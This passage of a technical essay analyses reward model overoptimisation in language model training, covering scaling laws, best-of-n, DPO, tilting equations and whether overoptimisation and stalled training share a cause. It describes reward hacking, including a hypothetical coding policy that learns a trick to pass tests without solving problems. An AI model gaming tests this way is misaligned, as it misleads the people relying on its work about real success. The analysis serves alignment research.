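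With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so this peak corresponds to picking from about 1,400 outputs. The gain returns to zero at $d=5$, or 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion outputs. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.79 and returns to zero at 148 nats. Reinforcement learning can cover such distances, so it can go much further past the peak than best-of-n can.

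The formulas are empirical, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula held beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so policy size mattered less than one might expect. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

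They also caution against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward. A policy can change substantially without affecting either the proxy reward or the true reward, and a small change can be enough to exploit the reward model.

One prompt from the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 outputs, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The clean curves are averages over many such prompts. The gold scores are evidently imperfect too, and the experiment could not measure how far they differ, if at all,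 from what people want.

The same rise and fall appeared in 2024 in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), rearranges the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

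In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summary rose and then fell. The smallest model's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO. With a weak KL constraint, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

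Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, so the fit is no reason to prefer the logarithm. The causes may also differ, because the reward model in ordinary reinforcement learning scores new outputs from the policy, whereas these methods use a fixed dataset throughout.

### How much the preference data can support

The 2022 formulas do not include the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that does. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

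$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across outputs and $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. In short, the gain scales as the square root of $\min(\log M, K)$.

Both parts of the limit follow from the fact that the largest of $m$ independent Gaussian draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A KL budget of $K$ nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ outputs, which gives a limit of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, so they cannot support a choice among more than $2M$.

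To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site. Then they applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts with 8,192 outputs each and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any $n$.

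The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were free of noise, and 95% to 96% when they were noisy, with about a third differing from the noise-free labels. It fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. It fitted clearly better than $\log M$ only for the larger proxies, and for the smallest proxy with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted very slightly better.

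If the law holds, more data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The evidence covers only part of the law, because the researchers fitted the peaks, which tests the effect of $M$ but not of $K$. They also did not train any policies, and their second method instead reweighted sampled outputs to imitate KL-penalised training.

The law is also an upper bound, which levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$. Further optimisation then brings no more gain, but the formula does not explain why true reward would fall.

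### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the amount of optimisation beyond which true reward declines while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep growing. For best-of-n, the threshold is a value of $n$.

Their analysis sorts a prompt's outputs by proxy reward and gives each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of the outputs at percentile $u$. The best of $n$ outputs has a percentile with density $nu^{n-1}$, so its expected true reward is

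$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

This formula depends on the proxy only through its ranking of the outputs. As $n$ grows, the density moves towards the top of the ranking, and at $n=64$ about half the picks come from the top 1%.

Suppose the bottom 50% of outputs in the proxy's ranking are wrong answers, the next 49% are right, and the top 1% are wrong answers that exploit the proxy. This proxy ranks a right answer above a wrong one 98% of the time. A single random output is right 49% of the time. The best-of-n output is right 93% of the time at $n=6$, which is the hacking threshold, but only 37% of the time at $n=100$ and less than 1% at $n=500$. The proxy's 98% accuracy does not prevent this decline, because stronger optimisation selects more often from the top 1%, where every answer is wrong.

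Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves, depending on how true reward changes at the two ends of the ranking:

| Curve of true reward | At the bottom of the ranking, true reward | At the top, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises with proxy rank | rises with proxy rank |
| Reward hacking: a rise, then a fall | rises | falls |
| "Reward grokking": a fall, then a rise | falls | rises |
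| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

For a softened version of best-of-n, which picks high-scoring outputs more often but not always, the threshold is where true reward and proxy rank have zero covariance.

True reward can change direction more than once as optimisation increases, although their theorem states that this is impossible for any bounded true reward. If the top 0.01% of outputs in the example above are right answers again, best-of-n is right 92% of the time at $n=7$, 6% at $n=500$ and 99% at $n=50{,}000$, so its curve changes direction twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove instead that the curve of true reward against $n$ changes direction no more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ has a single peak, the curve therefore has at most one.

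For questions with right and wrong answers, the early and late parts of the curve depend on different features of the proxy. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that going from one output to two helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With a very large $n$, the result depends only on whether the highest scores belong to right or wrong answers. Ordinary accuracy tests for reward models measure how often right answers outscore wrong ones, but can easily miss which kind gets the highest scores.

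Reward hacking of this kind seems fairly rare at values of $n$ that take little compute. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 outputs per prompt. The outputs in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall, with a peak at $n=2$ and a loss of 5.9 percentage points by $n=32$. Three others lowered performance from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. But 32 outputs are too few to reveal exploits that appear once in 10,000, and reinforcement learning can make such rare outputs common.

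### Why true reward falls instead of levelling off

The most obvious explanation is that optimisation selects for luck. An output with a very high proxy score is probably good but also probably overrated, just as the winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. If true reward $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and both Gaussian, then

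$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. True reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls. This kind of noise can therefore explain disappointing gains but not overoptimisation.

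Other kinds of error have different effects. For a true reward with an upper and a lower limit, Gui and colleagues work out what best-of-n does as $n$ grows without end:

| Error in the proxy | True reward as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, independent of quality | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent of quality | Rises, then levels off below the best |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the average of a random output |
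| Gaussian, but with the widest spread for bad outputs | Can end below the average of a random output |

The first three rows depend on how quickly large errors become rare. Under a Gaussian distribution, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so an extremely high score is strong evidence of quality. Under a Laplace distribution, each extra point reduces the probability by the same factor, so beyond some score, higher scores are no stronger evidence of quality. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are more common than under any exponential one, an extra point of error barely reduces the probability. The highest scores then come almost entirely from huge errors, and the outputs that receive them are no better than average.

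Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty does not solve this problem when the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward, even though they have almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no more true reward than it has. For example, if the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, errors above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 10,000 increases its average proxy reward by more than 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. The other 9,999 in 10,000 outputs are as good as before, so average true reward barely changes.

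The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. The researchers then searched directly for strings of tokens that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13 nats, which is very little reward for that much divergence. Neither test can rule out even rarer strings with enormous scores.

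Kwa and colleagues also prove that true reward keeps rising if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed a fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Dependence is probably the better explanation, because dependent errors can push true reward below its starting level, whereas heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality only return it to that level.

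The dependence can be simple. Yano and colleagues consider right and wrong answers whose scores both follow Gaussian distributions. Reward hacking occurs when right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread. Let $g$ be the difference between the means divided by the difference between the standard deviations. The highest-scoring wrong answer then catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

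$$n^\star=e^{g^2/2}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 outputs. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, it happens at about 7 outputs.

Bad outputs might well get the most erratic scores, since a reward model learns from comparisons between typical outputs and has to extrapolate to unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They call this extremal Goodhart and believe it caused most of the fall in true reward in their experiments.

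Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests why extrapolation matters so much. The proxy in their proof scores each output by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. An output that does not appear in the data, even indirectly, gets the overall average. For every policy that uses only this data, expected true reward then equals expected proxy reward, so raising proxy reward cannot lower true reward. On this view, limited data only limits the gain, and true reward falls because the reward model gives some outputs high scores that the data does not justify.

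The taxonomy's other two categories are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect optimising such a feature to behave like noise, wasting effort without lowering true reward. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

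### Which causes need a learned reward model

Only extrapolation from training data requires a learned reward model. Selection on noise affects any unreliable score, including direct human ratings. Heavy-tailed errors can occur only if the score has no upper limit, whether or not it is learned. Kwa and colleagues mention trading profits, which are heavy-tailed and involve no reward model. A program that marks answers 0 or 1 cannot produce such errors, and limiting the range of a learned reward also removes them. But overoptimisation can still occur when rewards are limited, as in the example with three outputs, where every reward was between 0 and 1.

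A pass-or-fail checker does make one form of overoptimisation impossible. If a share $a$ of a prompt's outputs pass, and the passing and failing outputs have average true rewards of $q_1$ and $q_0$, best-of-n with random tie-breaking has an expected true reward of

$$V(n)=q_1-(q_1-q_0)(1-a)^n$$

This moves steadily from the average of all outputs towards $q_1$, so best-of-n can help or harm on a given prompt, but it cannot first help and then harm.

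Reinforcement learning can lower true reward even without a learned reward model, because it changes which passing outputs are common. For example, a coding policy might usually give up, sometimes make an honest attempt that passes the tests 60% of the time, and very rarely use a trick that passes 95% of the time without solving the problem. At first, training replaces giving up with honest attempts, and true reward rises. As honest attempts become the most common output, the average reward approaches 0.6, so they have almost no advantage left, while the trick still has an advantage of about 0.35. The trick then becomes more common, and true reward falls towards zero. Hand-written bonuses, such as one for brevity, can lead to the same result.

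## The argument that both failures come from one equation

One equation covers both failures, which depend on how the true and proxy rewards vary across the outputs a policy is likely to produce. Parts of this equation appear in several papers, but apparently none uses it to argue that the failures are a single problem. The argument here is therefore reconstructed from their results.

### Tilting a policy towards the proxy reward

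Take one prompt and a starting policy $\pi_0$, and let $r(y)$ be the true reward of output $y$ and $\hat r(y)$ its proxy reward. With $s$ standing for one divided by the penalty strength, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem is

$$\pi_s(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{s\hat r(y)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{s\hat r(y)}$$

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The number $s$ measures the strength of optimisation. At $s=0$ the policy is unchanged, and as $s$ grows it concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward.

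A larger $s$ can correspond to longer training as well as to a weaker penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes this effect in diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images. If nothing keeps the model close to its original version, repeated updates make the tilt steadily stronger.

Taking the logarithm of $\pi_s(y)$ and differentiating gives

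$$\frac{d}{ds}\log\pi_s(y)=\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_s[\hat r]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average under $\pi_s$. The right-hand side is the output's advantage, so each output's probability grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to its advantage. For any quantity $f(y)$, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb{E}_s[f]=\sum_y \pi_s(y)\,f(y)\big(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_s[\hat r]\big)=\mathrm{Cov}_s(f,\hat r)$$

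The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high on the same outputs and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Putting the proxy reward and then the true reward in place of $f$ gives the first two of these results:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb{E}_s[\hat r]=\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat r),\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\mathbb{E}_s[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_s(r,\hat r),\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\|\pi_0)=s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat r)$$

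The third comes from writing the KL divergence as $s\,\mathbb{E}_s[\hat r]-\log Z(s)$ and differentiating. The product contributes $\mathbb{E}_s[\hat r]+s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat r)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(s)$ is $\mathbb{E}_s[\hat r]$, so subtracting it leaves $s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat r)$.

Early in optimisation, the proxy variance is still close to its starting value $\sigma^2$, so the proxy reward has risen by about $s\sigma^2$ and the KL divergence by about $s^2\sigma^2/2$. Eliminating $s$ gives a proxy gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula is exact for Gaussian rewards. The same steps give an early true gain of about $\rho\,\sigma_{\text{true}}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the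 standard deviation of the true reward.

The argument that the two failures are one problem rests on the covariance between the true and proxy rewards, $\mathrm{Cov}_s(r,\hat r)$, which equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. If the proxy's standard deviation is close to zero, neither reward changes, and the policy stalls. If both standard deviations are substantial and the correlation is positive, training works. If the correlation is negative, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, which is overoptimisation. This single quantity would then distinguish healthy training from both failures.

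### Published versions of the equation

The closest match is a working paper, *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025). It gives the same two rates for proxy and true reward, and Gaikwad notes that if the variance term is positive and the covariance is zero or negative, the proxy improves while true reward levels off or falls. Gaikwad tilts the distribution of situations a fixed policy encounters rather than the distribution of its outputs, but the calculus is identical. The paper does not discuss vanishing gradients.

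Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the total change in true reward instead of its rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_s[r]-\mathbb{E}_0[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_0\!\left(r,\ \frac{e^{s\hat r}}{Z(s)}\right)$$

This covariance uses outputs from the starting policy, so anyone with both rewards can estimate the effect of optimisation before training. When the researchers tested the method with a single reward, the estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt. They settled more slowly for large $s$, because a few high-scoring outputs then have most of the weight.

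A formula for a different training method comes nearest to covering both failures. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses a method that samples outputs, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that an output succeeds by the true criterion and $\hat p(y)$ the probability that it succeeds by a proxy criterion. Then

$$\frac{\text{true gain from using the proxy}}{\text{true gain from using the true criterion}}=\frac{\mathrm{CV}(\hat p)}{\mathrm{CV}(p)}\times\mathrm{Corr}(p,\hat p)$$

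where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A proxy that barely distinguishes between outputs gives almost no gain, and one with a negative correlation does harm.

The paper illustrates this with a choice among 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but each usually gives a reward close to either 0 or 1. The proxy counts a reward as a success if it exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the reliable option always succeeds and a typical volatile one succeeds 94% of the time, so the proxy barely distinguishes them. At 0.7 the figures are 99% and 37%, and the proxy works better than the true criterion. At 0.99 they are 1.5% and 6%, so training favours the volatile options and the average reward falls. Raising the threshold therefore takes training from a near-stall through rapid improvement to harm.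 This is probably the best published illustration of the argument that the two failures are one problem.

### A policy with three outputs

Exponential tilting can go through the same stages. Suppose a policy has three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploitative | 1% | −1 | 2 |

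The proxy is right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. Tilting gives:

| $s$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploitative | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy variance | Covariance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.090 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.160 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1.27 | 65% | 26% | 9% | 0.45 | 0.167 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.25 |
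| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 0.84 | 0.089 | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.91 |
| 2.30 | 31% | 35% | 35% | 1.04 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.35 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 1.45 | −0.292 | 0.50 | −0.45 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 93% | 1.93 | −0.870 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 4.18 |

True reward rises at first because the good output starts out ten times as common as the exploitative one. It peaks at $s\approx1.27$, where the covariance is zero. Khalaf and colleagues found the same condition at the peak for softened best-of-n. At $s\approx2.3$ the good and exploitative outputs are equally common, and their true rewards cancel out.

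The correlation between the two rewards is 0.61 under the starting policy, so someone who tested the proxy on typical outputs would think it fairly good. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that shows how much protection such a correlation gives. If $G$ is the proxy gain, and both gains are in units of the starting standard deviations, then

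$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \rho\,G-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the policy has moved, giving heavy weight to large increases in the probability of rare outputs. The term containing it is the largest loss that the uncorrelated part of the true reward can cause. In the three-output example, the bound is exact. At $s=1$ it gives $0.38-0.16$, a gain of 0.22 standard deviations. At $s=2$ both terms are about 1.25, so the gain is about zero.

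From about that point, the policy also meets the stricter definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which requires true reward to fall below that of the reference policy.

At $s=5$ the policy gives 93% of its probability to the exploitative output, and its true reward is close to the minimum. The proxy variance is down to 0.07, so the policy has almost stopped changing, which shows that overoptimisation can stall training.

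If the good and exploitative outputs are a thousand times rarer, with starting probabilities of 0.01% and 0.001%, the proxy variance falls about 900-fold, to 0.00014. Going from $s=0$ to $s=1$ then raises true reward by only 0.0001, instead of 0.07.

If the tilt continues through this stall, the policy passes from apparent inactivity to exploitation with almost no useful phase between them. The exploitative output's probability grows roughly as $e^{2s}$ while it is rare, and by $s=5.8$ it makes up half of all outputs. The good output never exceeds 1.6%, and true reward never exceeds 0.00025. A forecast based on samples from the starting policy would probably miss this, because 10,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including the exploitative output.

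Proxy variance can also be low because the scores are on a small scale. If the original example had proxy rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the variance would be 10,000 times smaller, but the policy would follow the same path, reaching each point at 100 times the original $s$. True reward would still peak at 0.167. A small scale therefore only delays the good and bad effects of optimisation, whereas rarity can remove nearly all the good ones, and the variance alone does not distinguish the two.

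### When errors make up most of the proxy reward

The most promising candidate for a common cause is low variance in the true reward. Write the proxy as $\hat r=r+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of the true reward across outputs. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

Suppose that the error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true reward on a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, the true reward accounts for $1/1.04$, or 96%, of the proxy variance. If its standard deviation is 0.1, it accounts for only $0.01/0.05$, or 20%. On the second prompt, true reward initially rises 100 times more slowly, and four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward comes from the error. Low variance in the true reward therefore both slows learning and makes the proxy unreliable.

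But optimising an unreliable proxy of this kind never lowers true reward. Since $e^{s\hat r}=e^{sr}e^{s\varepsilon}$, the true reward and the error stay independent under the tilt if they were independent under the starting policy. For every $s$, the covariance then equals $\mathrm{Var}_s(r)$, which cannot be negative. At a given $s$, true reward rises exactly as fast as it would with a perfect proxy. The argument requires $Z(s)$ to be finite, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

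The error reduces the true reward gained for a given KL divergence. If both parts are Gaussian, the gain is 98% of what a perfect proxy would achieve on the first prompt and 45% on the second. This matters to a developer who limits how far the policy may move, but true reward still rises on both prompts.

For true reward to fall, the error has to depend on quality. Without assuming independence,

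$$\mathrm{Cov}_s(r,\hat r)=\mathrm{Var}_s(r)+\mathrm{Cov}_s(r,\varepsilon)$$

so true reward falls exactly when $\mathrm{Cov}_s(r,\varepsilon)<-\mathrm{Var}_s(r)$. In words, the proxy must overrate bad outputs by enough to outweigh the real differences in quality. If the error's standard deviation is 0.2 and the true reward's is 1, this is impossible, even with a correlation of −1 between them. If the true reward's standard deviation is 0.1, any correlation below −0.5 is enough. Low true variance therefore does make a prompt more vulnerable to overoptimisation.

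*Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same conclusion. It studies how to steer a generative model with easily computed scores when the true reward is unavailable. It divides the variance of the true reward into a part that the scores can predict and a part that they cannot. If the model tilts towards the best possible prediction of true reward from the scores, true reward initially rises at a rate equal to the predictable variance. If it tilts towards an imperfect estimate of that prediction, the paper's formula guarantees an early gain only when the estimate's mean squared error is smaller than the predictable variance, so even a small error removes the guarantee when the scores can predict little.

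The same low variance also limits how fast true reward can fall. With an error standard deviation of 0.2, the maximum rate is 0.01 per unit of $s$, reached only when the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of −1 with the error. If the true reward has no variance, its expected value cannot change at all. So low true variance is better described as a shared risk factor for the two failures than as their common cause.

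### Whose variance is low

The phrase "low-variance prompt" can refer to either reward, and the case for unity looks stronger than it is if one forgets which. The possible cases are:

| Variance of true reward | Variance of proxy reward | Covariance | Effect of a stronger tilt | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Positive | Both rewards rise | A reward model that usually prefers better answers |
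| High | High | Near zero | Proxy rises, true reward stays level | A reward model that scores only an irrelevant feature |
| High | High | Negative | Overoptimisation | A reward model that prefers confident falsehoods to careful answers |
| High | Low | Near zero | Stall, though better outputs are common | A checker that passes sound and unsound reasoning alike |
| Low | High | Near zero | Proxy rises, true reward hardly changes | Equally wrong answers that a reward model ranks by length |
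| Low | Low | Near zero | Stall, harmless if the outputs are already good | Equally wrong answers that a checker fails |

The 2023 experiments on vanishing gradients mostly concern the last row, because they used the training score as the true goal. Work on reward hacking often concerns prompts where the proxy variance is high. When the two variances differ, so do the remedies. For example, a checker that passes every answer needs to make finer distinctions, but a reward model that ranks wrong answers by length needs to make fewer.

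In the fifth case, the policy changes considerably but true reward does not. For example, the policy may move towards very long answers, some of which may be much worse than the rest. The true variance then rises, and the covariance may turn negative. A prompt can therefore move from the fifth row of the table to the third during training, as the policy starts producing outputs that were previously rare.

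If the proxy variance is exactly zero, overoptimisation is impossible at that moment, because a covariance with a constant is zero. This is a problem for the argument that the two failures are one. If low proxy variance were their common cause, it should promote both, but it prevents overoptimisation while causing the failure to train.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary policy-gradient training. They show that the time needed to raise any reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\bar v^{-1/3}$, where $\bar v$ is the average proxy variance over the training prompts at the start of training. Cutting $\bar v$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem covers any reward function, including the true reward with its sign reversed, so low proxy variance must slow a fall in true reward as well as a rise.

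The theorem uses an average over prompts because training on one prompt can change the outputs on another, for better or worse. The tilting equation describes each prompt separately and leaves this effect out.

### Whether real training follows the equation

Actual algorithms do not stay on the ideal path that the equation describes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Exponential tilting achieves this limit exactly, and best-of-n, with $n$ up to 10,000, came close. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short at every KL divergence tested, even with the best settings from an extensive search.

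For any trained policy $\pi$, the change in true reward still equals the covariance between the true reward and the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. Under exponential tilting, this ratio depends only on the proxy reward. In real training, it also depends on which outputs the algorithm sampled and how the network generalises from them, so the proxy's variance and its correlation with the true reward no longer determine the change in true reward.

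Tilting also understates how badly training can stall. With two outputs, one of them good, tilting raises the good output's log-odds at a constant rate. Reaching even odds takes $s=4.6$ from a starting probability of 0.01 and $s=6.9$, or 50% more, from 0.001. Ordinary policy gradient gives rare outputs less weight, so it takes more than nine times as long from 0.001 as from 0.01. Because the tilting equation misses most of this slowdown, it describes overoptimisation better than it describes the failure to train.

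### A shared equation without a shared cause

Biologists use the same mathematics in the Price equation, which George Price published in its general form in 1972. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Without mutation, the change is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance is the variance of fitness, which gives Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection from 1930. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives both results and concludes that average fitness can never fall without mutation. In exponential tilting, outputs correspond to organisms, proxy reward to fitness, and true reward to a trait that selection may raise or lower.

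Suppose a farmer breeds cows for milk yield. If the cows are clones, selection achieves nothing, because their genes do not vary. If the herd is diverse and the cows with the highest yields tend to carry genes for low fertility, fertility falls. The Price equation describes both herds correctly, but they have different problems, which the farmer cannot solve in the same way.

The equation is general because it assumes very little. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), which extends the equation from natural selection to learning algorithms, calls its basic forms "simply notational descriptions for change". The tilting result also assumes very little, since it follows from the definition of the tilted policy whatever the rewards are. The fact that both failures satisfy the equation is therefore weak evidence that they have a common origin.

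Dividing the covariance by the proxy variance shows where the causes separate:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb{E}_s[r]=b_s\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat r),\qquad b_s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_s(r,\hat r)}{\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat r)}$$

Here $b_s$ is the slope of the line that best predicts true reward from proxy reward. Near-zero proxy variance causes a stall whatever the slope, and a negative slope causes overoptimisation whenever the variance is not zero. Either failure can occur without the other. With a perfect proxy, $b_s$ is always 1, so true reward never falls, but a policy with very rare good outputs still stalls. If the three outputs in the example start with equal probabilities, the proxy variance is 0.67, well above zero, but the slope is −0.5, so true reward falls from the first step.

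## The argument that the two failures are separate

The argument for two problems makes three claims about training, based on the distinction between variance and slope. Each failure can occur without the other, each depends on a different property of the reward, and fixing one can leave the other in place. Razin and colleagues prove and test much of the second claim. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction.

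### Each failure without the other

Neuropsychologists face a similar question when they ask whether two abilities depend on the same part of the brain. If one patient understands speech but cannot produce it, that is only weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because speaking may be harder. If a second patient speaks fluently but understands nothing, a single damaged ability can hardly explain both cases. This pattern is called a double dissociation.

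The 2023 classification experiments show that training can fail without overoptimisation. The reward was exactly right, so overoptimisation was impossible, but reinforcement learning still failed on examples where the correct label was initially improbable.

Best-of-n never changes the model's weights, so it has no gradient that could vanish. True reward can still rise and then fall as $n$ grows, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found again in standard best-of-n. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, DPO and selection among finished outputs. Because overoptimisation appears with all three methods, it is unlikely to come from the policy gradient.

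Best-of-n also requires less of a reward model, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n at any $n$, however small the differences between its scores, because the truly best candidate is always selected. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model can still be extremely slow.

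Best-of-n cannot suffer a vanishing gradient, but it can fail to improve for much the same reason, which limits this half of the dissociation. Low variance doesn't affect best-of-n when it comes from scores on a small scale, but does when it comes from good outputs being rare. If one output in 1,000 is good, best-of-n needs 693 samples for an even chance of including one.

### Direction and flatness

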